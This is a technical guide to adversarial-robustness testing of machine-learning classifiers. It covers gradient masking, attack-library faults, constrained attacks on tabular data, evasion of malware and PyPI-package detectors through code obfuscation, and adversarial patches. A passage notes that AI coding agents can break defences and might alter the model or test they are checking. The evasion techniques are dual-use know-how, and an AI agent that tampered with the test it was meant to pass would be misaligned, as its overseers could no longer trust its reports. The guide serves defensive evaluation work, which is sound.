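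All the SoundnessBench problems in the 2025 verification competition had counterexamples, so a claim of proof probably meant a bug, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In the 2026 competition, 8 of 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The number of these failures ranged from 1 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems in the main track, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. Ladner and colleagues count both kinds of failure together, so their totals don't show how many certificates were false.

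Rounding adds some uncertainty to a certificate even if the verifier has no bugs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the decision boundary can get different classes on different systems. A tester should therefore record the software and number format that the certificate assumes, and run attacks on the certified inputs using the deployed model. A successful attack within the certified budget would expose a fault in the verifier or a mismatch between the verified and deployed models.

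## When does a test report more robustness than the model has?

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, or because the attack missed one that exists. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the model. Anything that makes the attack miss adversarial examples therefore raises the score, whether the cause is the model's gradients, the attack's settings or a bug in the attack library.

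### A masked gradient worked out by hand

Take the linear model that scores an input as 2a − 3b + c + 0.1 and outputs class 1 if the score is positive. Now multiply the score by 1,000:

s = 1000 · (2a − 3b + c + 0.1)

Positive scores stay positive and negative scores stay negative, so the model gives the same answer as before on every input. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), the score rises from 0.9 to 900. The cross-entropy loss for an input in class 1 is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient is

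∇L = −1/(1 + eˢ) · (2000, −3000, 1000)

With s = 900, the fraction is about 10⁻³⁹¹. The smallest positive number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can store is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

When the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the fast gradient sign method returns the original input. Projected gradient descent from the same starting point also returns it, however many steps it takes. The test therefore reports that the input is safe at every budget. But an L-infinity change of ε can still lower the score by 6,000ε, which brings it from 900 to zero at ε = 0.15. Just above that budget, the answer flips, as it did before the multiplication.

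Random starts help very little. With a budget of 0.2, the model already misclassifies only about one random starting point in 85, and the gradient is still zero almost everywhere else. In an image with thousands of values, a random start is far less likely to be misclassified.

The tester can fix this by using the gradient of the score instead of the gradient of the loss. The score's gradient is (2000, −3000, 1000), which has the same signs as before, and a one-step attack at ε = 0.2 lowers the score to −300. Dividing the logits by a constant before calculating the loss also works, because it doesn't change the model's decisions. For a model with at least three classes, ART's Auto-PGD can use the difference of logits ratio, set with `loss_type="difference_logits_ratio"`.

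Real networks can have the same fault. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, pushes a network's last layer to such extreme values that the gradient becomes unusable. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained such a network on handwritten digits. Its robust accuracy was 95% under projected gradient descent but fell to 1% once the attack used the logits.

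### Missing gradients and random gradients

Some models contain a step that makes the output jump, such as rounding or JPEG compression. The gradient of such a step is zero or doesn't exist, which is called *shattered gradients*. Suppose the original linear model, without the factor of 1,000, first rounds each feature to the nearest tenth. The gradient is then zero at almost every input, as in Goodfellow's rounding example, so the one-step attack again changes nothing.

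The remedy is *backward pass differentiable approximation*, which ART applies by default to filters attached to the estimator. The attack keeps the rounding for predictions but ignores it when calculating gradients, which restores the direction (2, −3, 1). At ε = 0.16, the attack produces (0.44, 0.46, 0.34), which the model rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and scores at −0.3. The approximate gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, because the tester checks the result on the real model. For a step that alters the input more drastically than rounding, the tester needs a closer substitute, such as a smooth function that behaves similarly.

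Other defences randomly rotate, crop or add noise to each image before classifying it. A gradient exists, but it is different every time. Suppose the true gradient for one feature is 2 and the randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 10. A single calculation gets the sign wrong 42% of the time, so the attack wanders almost at random. *Expectation over transformation* averages over k random draws:

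g = (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓL(tⱼ(x), y)

where tⱼ is the jth random transformation. With 100 draws, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1 and the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. Each step of the attack now costs 100 gradient calculations instead of one.

A model can appear fully robust if the attack doesn't average noisy gradients. In *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial from SecML-Torch, another attack library, a model with a very noisy loss keeps 100% robust accuracy under Foolbox's projected gradient descent.

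A randomised defence also makes it harder to decide what counts as a failure. If the model misreads an altered image on 30% of random draws, a test with one prediction per image will usually count the image as safe. An attacker who can submit the image ten times will get at least one wrong answer 97% of the time. The test should use as many attempts per image as the threat model allows the attacker.

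### Attacks that leave out the defence

An attack with good gradients can still miss a defence's weakness if it optimises the wrong objective. Suppose the original linear model has a detector that rejects any input with b above 0.45. The standard attack at ε = 0.2 produces (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which fools the classifier, but the detector rejects it. A tester who counts rejections as safe would record a success for the defence.

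An *adaptive attack* takes the detector into account. It lowers a and c as before but stops b at 0.45, giving (0.4, 0.45, 0.3). The score is −0.15 and the detector accepts the input, so the attack succeeds within the same budget.

For a neural network, the tester usually has to include every part of the defence in the quantity that the attack minimises. If a detector has its own score, the attack must keep that score low while pushing the classifier towards an error. If the defence averages several networks, the attack must target the average. A fixed set of attacks cannot cover every such design.

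### Inflated results since 2018

According to Talluri, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner identified useless gradients as a systematic failure in defence research in 2018 and broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini, Athalye and others published their testing guidelines the following year, but Pintor and colleagues point out that 13 defences published after that also had inflated results.

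TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, generally produces real robustness. In 2025, however, a team led by J. W. Li found that certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight on the adversarial part of the loss can make it mask gradients. According to Talluri, Li's team also proposed a diagnostic for the problem and found that adding Gaussian noise in training reduces it. A good result for one TRADES model therefore doesn't carry over to another trained with different settings, and developers have to test the model they plan to release.

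The other case is *diffusion-based purification*, in which an image generator adds noise to the input and then removes it, in the hope of removing the attack too. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found that earlier tests calculated gradients through the generator incorrectly and judged each image on a single random purification. With correct gradients and proper sampling, robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate study, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion. Talluri suggests at least 50 random draws for each evaluation of such defences, and notes that Kassis and colleagues tested only images.

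### Six failures and how to detect them

Researchers used to find these mistakes by studying one defence at a time. Pintor and colleagues turned that experience into six automatic tests:

| What goes wrong | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software can't calculate it | Calculate it for a few inputs | Approximate the step that causes the problem |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | See whether the loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points within 0.001 of the input | Average over random draws |
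| The attack returns its last attempt instead of its best | Look for adversarial examples earlier in the run | Keep the best attempt |
| The attack stops too early | See whether the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| The attack targets a simplified version of the model | Look for inputs that fool the simplified version but not the real one | Attack the whole system |
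| The attack gets stuck | Remove the budget and see whether the attack still fails | Change the loss |

They applied the tests to seven defences whose original evaluations had one or more of these faults. For each defence they repeated the original attack, ran Auto-PGD with two different losses, and then repaired the attack according to the warnings. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images:

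| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
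| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Sometimes the attack simply ran for too few steps. The original test of ensemble diversity, a group of networks trained to differ from one another, used only ten steps of projected gradient descent. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. Attacks on other defences took more work to fix. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, which makes its loss extremely jagged. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 random points at each step, and judging by the warnings, even that attack could be improved.

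For JPEG compression, the first three results come from attacks on the network without the compression, so those attacks did not account for the defence. The tested version also had an extra layer that gave misleading gradients. An attack that approximated both the compression and this layer, and was optimised for confident errors, reduced robust accuracy to 1%.

Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, fixed some of these failures but not others. The better loss also depended on the defence. DLR was much stronger against distillation, while cross-entropy was much stronger against the two defences that reject suspicious inputs, Turning a Weakness into a Strength and deep neural rejection. A tester who ran Auto-PGD with only one of these losses would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one of the seven defences.

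Pintor's team also tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, with robust accuracies of 0% and 48%. Neither triggered a warning, so the tests don't flag every model. They did flag all six of the more recent models the team examined, because an attack with no budget limit still failed on some images. It failed on two to five images out of ten for five of the models, and on all ten for the model by Stutz and colleagues.

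Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which goes further than their evidence. An attack that gets stuck with an unlimited budget may also get stuck with a budget of 8/255, but they didn't produce lower robust accuracies for these models. The warning is a good reason to try another attack, but it doesn't measure how inflated the result is. They also acknowledge that a test that triggers no warnings may still miss a weakness that a better attack would find.

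### Faults in the attack libraries

Returning the last attempt instead of the best one sounds harmless, since later attempts ought to be better. The linear model with the added unit shows why it isn't:

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1 + 10 · max(0, b − 0.45)

Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) with ε = 0.2 and a step size of 0.06, projected gradient descent succeeds at step 4, when it reaches (0.40, 0.42, 0.30) and a score of −0.06. At step 5 it follows the gradient and increases b again, to 0.48, which is past the bend at 0.45, and the score goes back up to 0.06. Step 6 undoes step 5, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. If it returns only the last point, it succeeds when run for 40 steps but fails when run for 41.

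Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the projected gradient descent code of ART 1.11.0, CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, which they describe as the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks. In ART it affected the NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions. The original attack on k-winners-take-all found and then discarded an adversarial example for 23% of images. The figure was 33% for random input transformations and 12% for a Windows malware detector.

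It is unclear whether ART has since corrected the fault. NewReleases lists no fixes in version 1.20.0, and HEART's guide to the attack still gives "last sample of attack path returned" as a cause of failure. Neither source rules out a correction in another release after 1.11.0. A team should therefore check the version it uses for the fault, which takes only a few lines of code.

The second problem concerns ART's version of Auto-PGD. AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, ran attack implementations on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack received an *optimality* score, based on the curve of robust accuracy against budget:

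optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the curve for the attack being measured, and A* is the area for the best result that any attack achieved on each image. A₀ is the area if accuracy stayed at its clean level up to the budget at which the best results bring it to zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 90% and that budget is 16 colour steps, so A₀ is 0.9 × 16 = 14.4. If A* is 4.4 and A is 6.4, the optimality is (14.4 − 6.4) / (14.4 − 4.4) = 8/10, or 80%. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%.

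On the CIFAR-10 networks, the implementations compared as follows:

| Norm | Auto-PGD, original code | Auto-PGD, ART |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 97.5% | 77.5% |
| L1 (the sum of all the changes) | 90.9% | 25.6% |

The L1 comparison is less fair than it looks, because the 90.9% comes from a later version of Auto-PGD designed for that norm. The L-infinity gap is better evidence, but the limit on passes through the model explains much of it. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful budget, and ART's five random starts used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets. A tester who runs the attack at one fixed budget, with no limit on passes, wouldn't have this problem, and the extra starts might help.

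The default hasn't changed. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* still gives `nb_random_init` as 5 for Auto-PGD. The original code uses 1.

The original code isn't always the better choice either. On ImageNet, under L-infinity, it scored 39.1%, while another library's version of the same attack, which used a different loss by default, scored 97%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. Most teams won't have time to do that, but they can run a second library's version of the attack on the same images and investigate any large difference.

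Many invalid-gradient warnings in ART's log mean that the attack wasn't working properly. According to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes, the fast gradient method and projected gradient descent replace invalid gradient values with zero and log a warning. This keeps a long run from crashing, but a feature whose gradient is set to zero doesn't change in that step.

### Checks for every test

Three checks catch many of these problems, and none of them requires knowledge of how the defence works.

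**Accuracy should approach zero at a huge budget.** On a 0-to-1 scale, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey. The model must then classify them all the same way, so on a balanced ten-class test set it can't get more than 10% right. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other. If accuracy stays high at budgets this large, the attack is broken.

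Running an attack for more steps should not raise robust accuracy. If it does, the attack is probably discarding successful adversarial examples. If robust accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the attack stopped too early.

**Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones.** RobustBench checks for this automatically and marks a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack.

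The script below runs all three checks. It reuses the wrapped `classifier` from the first script and assumes that `x_test` and `y_test` contain only images the model classifies correctly and their labels.

```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.evasion import ProjectedGradientDescent, SquareAttack

def survives(attack):
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)
    return classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

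def pgd(eps, steps):
    return ProjectedGradientDescent(
        estimator=classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=eps,
        eps_step=eps / 4, max_iter=steps, num_random_init=0,
    )

runs = {n: survives(pgd(8 / 255, n)) for n in (10, 11, 40, 41)}
for n, correct in runs.items():
    print(n, "steps:", correct.mean())

always = np.all(list(runs.values()), axis=0)
print("Found, then lost:", (runs[41] & ~always).sum())
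print("Accuracy at a budget of 1:", survives(pgd(1.0, 100)).mean())

square = SquareAttack(
    estimator=classifier, norm=np.inf, eps=8 / 255, max_iter=5000
)
print("Fooled only by Square Attack:", (always & ~survives(square)).sum())
```

Without a random start, all four runs at 8/255 follow the same path, apart from tiny rounding differences. If 10 steps fool the model and 41 don't, the longer run passed through an adversarial example and failed to return it. The script uses neighbouring step counts because an attack that alternates between success and failure, like the one above, could give the same result at 10, 20 and 40 steps. It is normal for Square Attack to be the only attack that fools the model on a few images, but a large number of such images suggests that the gradients are masked.

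No single check is enough. The linear model multiplied by 1,000 passes the second check, because its accuracy is the same at every number of steps, but it fails the first, and a label-only attack reveals its weakness in the third. Passing all three doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. Pintor and colleagues cite work showing that a test can follow published guidelines and still overestimate robustness.

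### Auto-ART's automatic screening

Auto-ART, the framework Talluri describes, runs its checks before the attacks that need more compute. Its main test for gradient masking averages the length of the loss gradient over the test inputs, as ART's `loss_sensitivity` does. It treats a result above 0.1 as a sign of masking.

The test gives the wrong result for the linear example both before and after the multiplication by 1,000. It flags the original model, which has a usable gradient with a length of about 1.08. After the multiplication, the gradient is zero and the model passes. The 0.1 threshold was meant for image networks, not a three-feature model, but no threshold of this kind can flag a gradient of zero.

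Auto-ART also has two supporting signals: a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that changes a lot when the tester adds noise to the input. In one description of the system, two of the three signals must agree before Auto-ART reports masking. The multiplied model would trigger only the gap signal, so Auto-ART still wouldn't report masking.

Talluri reports that the full system detected masking in about 11 of 12 set-ups known to have it (92%). Without the gradient-length test, the rate fell to 67%. But Talluri chose the 0.1 threshold to reach 92% on those same 12 set-ups, so the figure doesn't predict performance on new models. It also doesn't show how often the system raises false alarms. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the gradient-length test flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, 60.27% and 43.21%. Less robust models often have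 steeper gradients, so the test may have detected weakness instead of masking.

A second measure, the Robustness Diagnostic Index, compares the distance between classes inside the network with the spread within each class. If the average distance between class centres is 10 and the average distance of inputs from their own centre is 3, the index is (10 − 3)/10 = 0.7. Its ranking of the ten models agreed well with AutoAttack's (rank correlation 0.82). But it uses only unmodified inputs, so it can't be used to tell whether an attack would succeed on any of them.

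Some of Talluri's figures conflict. The text gives about 360 GPU-seconds per model for a full AutoAttack run, but the runtime table gives 1,080 to 5,420 seconds. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness across norms as 23.5 percentage points. In the experiments, that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 points is the drop from L-infinity accuracy to the worst case.

Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and that all the tests used CIFAR-10. Starting with diagnostics that need little compute is sensible, and the comparison of white-box and black-box attacks is sound. For now, a team could use Auto-ART's warnings to decide where to look first, but it shouldn't skip an attack just because the screening found nothing.

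### AI agents that break defences

Adaptive attacks have traditionally required an expert to read a defence's code, work out why standard attacks fail and write a new one. Automating this work would make both thorough testing and real attacks easier. An early approach, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches through combinations of existing attacks, loss functions and settings. Pintor and colleagues note that it beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation.

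AI agents can go further, because they can write new code for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, tests whether agents can break 24 defences written like homework exercises and 51 taken from researchers' code. General-purpose coding agents built for other benchmarks broke none of them. The benchmark's own agent, which follows a human expert's process in four steps, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 9 of the 51 real defences.

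Talluri quotes slightly different results from the same benchmark. One agent scored 75% on the exercises and 13% on the real defences, and another with a stronger language model scored 54% and 21%. In both accounts, the agents did much better on the exercises. The exercises and the real defences call for the same kinds of attack, so the main obstacle with the real defences was messy research code.

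These results date from 2025. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, including at understanding unfamiliar code, so the success rates are best treated as a minimum. A team that relies on attackers lacking the skill or patience to study its defence should assume that an agent can do much of that work.

Testers can use agents too. If an agent produces an adversarial example, a short script can confirm that the change is within the budget and that the model misclassifies the image. The team should run that script itself on an untouched copy of the model, in case the agent altered the model or the test. An agent's failure is much harder to interpret, because it may mean that the defence works or only that the agent couldn't get the code to run.

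## How does testing change for tables, malware and physical objects?

A perturbation budget, which uses a norm to limit the size of a change, suits photographs because a picture with slightly different colours is still a picture. But a tiny change to one column can make a loan record impossible, changing one byte can stop a program from running, and an attacker can make a sticker on a road sign as bright as they like. For these inputs, the tester has to describe what the attacker can do rather than rely on a perturbation budget alone.

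Take a loan of $10,000 at 12% a year, repaid monthly over 36 months. The monthly instalment follows from the other terms:

instalment = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the amount, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of months. Here it is $332.14. Suppose the model receives each feature on a 0-to-1 scale, with ages covering 80 years and amounts up to $40,000. It stores the term in two columns, "36 months" and "60 months", and puts a 1 in the correct column and a 0 in the other. This is called *one-hot encoding*.

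| Change to the application | L-infinity | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Age falls from 35 to 33 | 0.025 | No |
| Amount falls to $9,500, instalment stays at $332.14 | 0.013 | No, the instalment must be $315.54 |
| Term changes to 60 months, instalment falls to $222.44 | 1 | Yes |

A budget of 0.1 allows the two impossible changes but forbids the one an applicant can make by ticking a different box. It also lets an attack set the term columns to 0.9 and 0.1, values that no real loan could have.

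### Searching for valid records

A tester needs to know which features are fixed, what values the others may take, and how they depend on one another. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines such rules for five real datasets. In the credit data, an attacker can't change the 19 features that the lender controls. In the network data, no packet may exceed 1,500 bytes, and an attacker can't reduce the number of connections. In the phishing data, a web address can't be shorter than the hostname inside it.

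ART's `mask` setting keeps chosen features fixed, and `clip_values` keeps values within allowed ranges. But *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that ART doesn't support dependencies between features.

TabularBench uses the Constrained Adaptive Attack, which handles all three kinds of rule. The first part is a version of projected gradient descent that subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. If the hostname has 20 characters and the whole address has 18, the penalty grows with the difference, here 2, so the gradient pushes the record back towards satisfying the rule. The attack also repairs some features directly. The second part is a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It creates 100 new candidate records in each of 100 rounds and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few rules.

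CaFA, another attack for tables, can find some of the rules itself. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), it searches the data for combinations of values that never occur together, changes each feature based on its type, then uses a logic solver to adjust any record that breaks a rule. Someone who knows the field needs to check these rules, since a combination may be missing from the data only because it is rare.

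A tester can add dependencies to ART's black-box attacks by repairing each record before the model sees it:

```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.evasion import HopSkipJump
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier

def predict(x):
    return np.eye(2, dtype=np.float32)[classify(repair(x))]

target = BlackBoxClassifier(
    predict, input_shape=(x_test.shape[1],), nb_classes=2, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0)
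)
attack = HopSkipJump(classifier=target, norm=2)
x_adv = repair(attack.generate(x=x_test, mask=can_change))

print("Still correct:", (classify(x_adv) == y_test).mean())
```

`classify` returns the model's class numbers, and `can_change` holds a 1 for each feature the attacker controls and a 0 for the rest. `repair` is the tester's own function. For the loan, it would round the amount to whole dollars, set the larger of the two term columns to 1 and the other to 0, and recalculate the instalment. It can also enforce limits in real units, such as a minimum loan of $8,000. Running `repair` on the original records should leave them unchanged; if it doesn't, one of the rules is wrong.

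### How invalid records distort a result

A November 2026 experiment on network traffic shows what happens without such rules. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a CatBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees that labels traffic as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack. The model used four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The last two were one-hot encoded. The model classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test samples correctly.

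The standard version of HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1. AURORA, the team's open-source testing tool, gives less weight to examples that are invalid or very far from the original, which reduced the figure to 0.12%. The team also ran a version that, after the attack, rounds whole-number features and picks one category per feature. It changed 42.9% of the answers, all with validly encoded records. The true danger was therefore about half the standard run's figure and hundreds of times the weighted one.

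A2PM, an attack designed for tables, did far better than HopSkipJump or ZOO. It changed 89.2% of the answers and took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. ZOO changed none, as expected with decision trees.

AURORA combines its measurements into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust:

| Attacks used | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard versions | 83 | 73 |
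| Versions adapted to tables, plus A2PM | 65 | 13 |

Most of the 60-point gap in the worst case comes from adding a better attack, A2PM, rather than from validity rules. A2PM appears only in the second row, and without it the published figures give a worst-case score of about 56 for the adapted attacks. The score of 73 is also flawed because one of its three components is the loss of accuracy, which AURORA doesn't discount for invalid examples. Nearly all of the 27 points lost come from that component.

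The validity checks are also fairly weak. They cover how each feature is encoded but not dependencies between features, which Silva and colleagues leave for later work. AURORA's distance limit allows an example to switch both its protocol and its connection state without losing any weight. A real attacker may be unable to make both changes and still carry out the attack, so even 42.9% and 89.2% could be too high.

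Filtering out invalid examples only after an attack can also make a model look much more robust than it is. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club loans, using ten gradient steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. When they ran the attack without validity rules and then removed the impossible records, an average of 3.7 successful examples remained. With the same budget, an attack that corrected the instalment as it ran and changed only the fields an applicant controls found an average of 2,832.3.

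Rules about validity and rules about control can have opposite effects on an attack's success. On a dataset of online card payments, enforcing valid categories during the attack produced more usable examples, but restricting the attack to fields that a fraudster can change reduced the number again. A test with only the validity rules would overstate the danger from that fraudster. *FraudBench* also found that the choice of rules can change which type of model looks most robust, so a team could choose the wrong model.

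Many published tests still leave these rules out. For example, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) assumes the attacker can change every feature, and acknowledges that its largest budgets may be unrealistic for some network features.

### Results from TabularBench

TabularBench covers more than 200 trained models. It attacks only the inputs that someone would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses and bad loans, and counts an invalid example as a failed attack. This table gives the percentage of those inputs that five types of neural network classified correctly, before and after attack, with ordinary training:

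| Model | Phishing, before | Phishing, after | Bad loans, before | Bad loans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6 | 8.9 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 94.4 | 10.8 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 92.5 | 49.5 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| STG | 93.3 | 58.0 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 93.4 | 11.0 | 67.4 | 0.4 |

The five models' accuracy differs by at most two points on unmodified phishing addresses but by up to 49 points under attack, so ordinary accuracy would not have helped in choosing between them. Testing with attacks that ignore the rules would have helped little more, because Simonetto and colleagues found that, for models with ordinary training, robustness to unconstrained attacks had no relation to robustness to attacks that obey the rules.

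Concentrating on one class also helps because overall accuracy can mislead when that class is rare. In one of the card-fraud datasets in *FraudBench*, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that labels every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate. Robust accuracy over the whole dataset would be just as uninformative. A tester should attack the fraudulent payments and report how many the model still catches.

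The benchmark's malware results should be read with more caution. All five models kept at least 93% accuracy under attack, and Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust. But the attack had a small L2 budget and only ten gradient steps for records with 24,222 features. It also changed numbers extracted from the programs instead of the programs themselves, and detectors do much worse when attackers change the programs.

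### Changing the program instead of its features

A malware detector first converts a program into numerical features, such as the file's length and the number of libraries it imports, and the model uses only those numbers. An ART attack on the model changes only these numbers. The attack might show that the detector fails if the program imports four fewer libraries, but the program may need all of them to run. There may be no program with the features that the attack produces.

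Attacks on network traffic classifiers can also produce feature values that no real traffic could have. *Evaluating Resilience of Encrypted Traffic Classification against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Maarouf, Sattar and Matrawy, 2021) used ART to run ZOO, projected gradient descent and DeepFool on five features of encrypted traffic: its duration, and the longest and average gaps between packets in each direction. The attacks greatly reduced the classifiers' accuracy. But an average gap can't be longer than the longest gap, and none of these attacks enforces that. Even if the values are consistent, the attacker still has to send packets with that timing.

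IBM's Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET) changes the object itself. The tester lists permitted transformations, each of which should leave the object valid and working. URET then searches for a sequence of them that fools the model. For tables, the tester can also supply functions that update dependent features after each change.

One of its experiments involved domain names generated by malware, which uses them to find the server that controls it. The permitted transformations were adding, deleting or replacing a character, up to three times. In its most thorough mode, URET searches like this:

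1. It makes every permitted single change to a name such as `lfjx.com`, which gives `lfjz.com`, `lajx.com` and so on.
2. It extracts the features of each new name, runs the model and calculates the loss.
3. It stops if one of the names fools the model. Otherwise it keeps the three names with the highest loss and repeats the process from each.

URET can also rank changes from a table of their past effects or with a trained model, which is usually faster but less successful than the thorough search. In the domain-name experiment, the classifier was 93% accurate on unmodified names. The thorough search fooled it on 85% of names, with an average of 1.24 changes, while random changes fooled it on 23%.

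Eykholt and colleagues then tried combining this search with an ordinary attack, projected gradient descent. They used the attack to find features that would fool the model, then used URET to search for a name with similar features. The success rate fell to 56%, and the average time per name rose from 0.36 to 22.8 seconds. The team thinks this was probably because some of the target features matched no possible name.

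The difference also matters for training. With ordinary training, a classifier got 19% of URET's adversarial names right and had a clean accuracy of 92%. Training on adversarial features raised its score on those names to 29% but lowered its clean accuracy to 82%. Training on real adversarial names raised the score to 45% with no loss of clean accuracy.

In a second experiment, URET attacked five mortgage-approval models, making at most two changes per application. The thorough search succeeded on 58% of applications for the most accurate model, 92% for another and 100% for the other three. However, the seven features it could change included age, gender and race, so these success rates overstate what an applicant could do. The results are still useful for a fairness review because they show that the models are sensitive to such features.

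The third experiment used Windows malware. URET could rename sections of a file, add imports, compress the file or make three other changes meant to keep it working. It altered 38 of 93 programs so that the model under test no longer detected them. The team then submitted these 38 to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of commercial scanners. The average detection rate was 58%, compared with 82% for the original programs, and one scanner detected only 6%. The sample is small, but URET had not used these scanners in its search for effective changes.

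### Disguised Python packages

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors of malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The researchers' attack rewrites a package's source code without changing what it does. It can encode or split up suspicious text such as web addresses, rename functions, add useless code, or replace `import os` with the equivalent `__import__("os")`. An optimiser tries combinations of these changes and keeps those that lower the detector's score. The researchers used unit tests and some real malicious packages to check that the rewritten code still worked.

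They set each detector to flag 1% of harmless packages and measured the share of malicious ones it caught:

| Detector | Original packages | Disguised packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost after adversarial training | 95.64% | 86.81% |

GuardDog uses fixed rules instead of a trained model. It caught few packages at this setting even before the attack, so its 1% is weak evidence of how well it withstands disguise. The fall in XGBoost's figure is much more informative. The last row is a fair test of retraining because the researchers optimised new disguises against the retrained model. However, these disguises used the same kinds of rewriting as in training, so 86.81% may not hold for a new technique.

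The benefit was much smaller on real uploads. Over 80 days, Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 package releases, of which 354 were malicious. The original XGBoost model caught 242 of them and the retrained one caught 246. The retrained model found six more obfuscated packages but two fewer unobfuscated ones. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages the two models detected used any of these disguises, so there were few packages on which retraining could help.

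An ART attack on a malware detector's features may overstate the detector's weakness by producing features that no working program has, or understate it by missing rewrites that change many features at once. A tester can use the attack to find the features the model relies on most, but should rewrite and rescan real files before reporting a detection rate.

### How an adversarial patch is made

An adversarial patch goes on or near an object. It covers a limited area, but the attacker can change the colours within that area completely. A person can easily see a patch, but HEART's *Creating Adversarial Patches* points out that someone overseeing the system may not expect it to affect the model.

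An attack on a digital photograph has to work on only one image. A patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker optimises it over many images and random transformations:

minimise over P: average over x and t of J(x with t(P) pasted in)

Here P is the patch, x is an image, t is a random choice of position, size, rotation and brightness, and J is low when the attack succeeds. This is the same averaging that attacks use against randomised defences. In each round, the attack does the following:

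1. It pastes a transformed copy of the patch into each image in a batch.
2. It runs the model and calculates the gradient of J with respect to the patch's colours.
3. It updates the patch and clips any colours outside the valid range.

Because the patch can overfit, as a model can, the tester should measure its success on images that played no part in the optimisation.

Printing adds two more requirements. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimise

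highest objectness + 0.01 · NPS + 2.5 · TV

*Objectness* is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, total variation, penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. Without a TV term, one of their patches reduced objectness by 33%. With a TV weight of 2.5, the reduction was 79%, but with a weight of 40 the patch became almost a single colour and the reduction fell to 47%.

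### Detectors and ART's patch attacks

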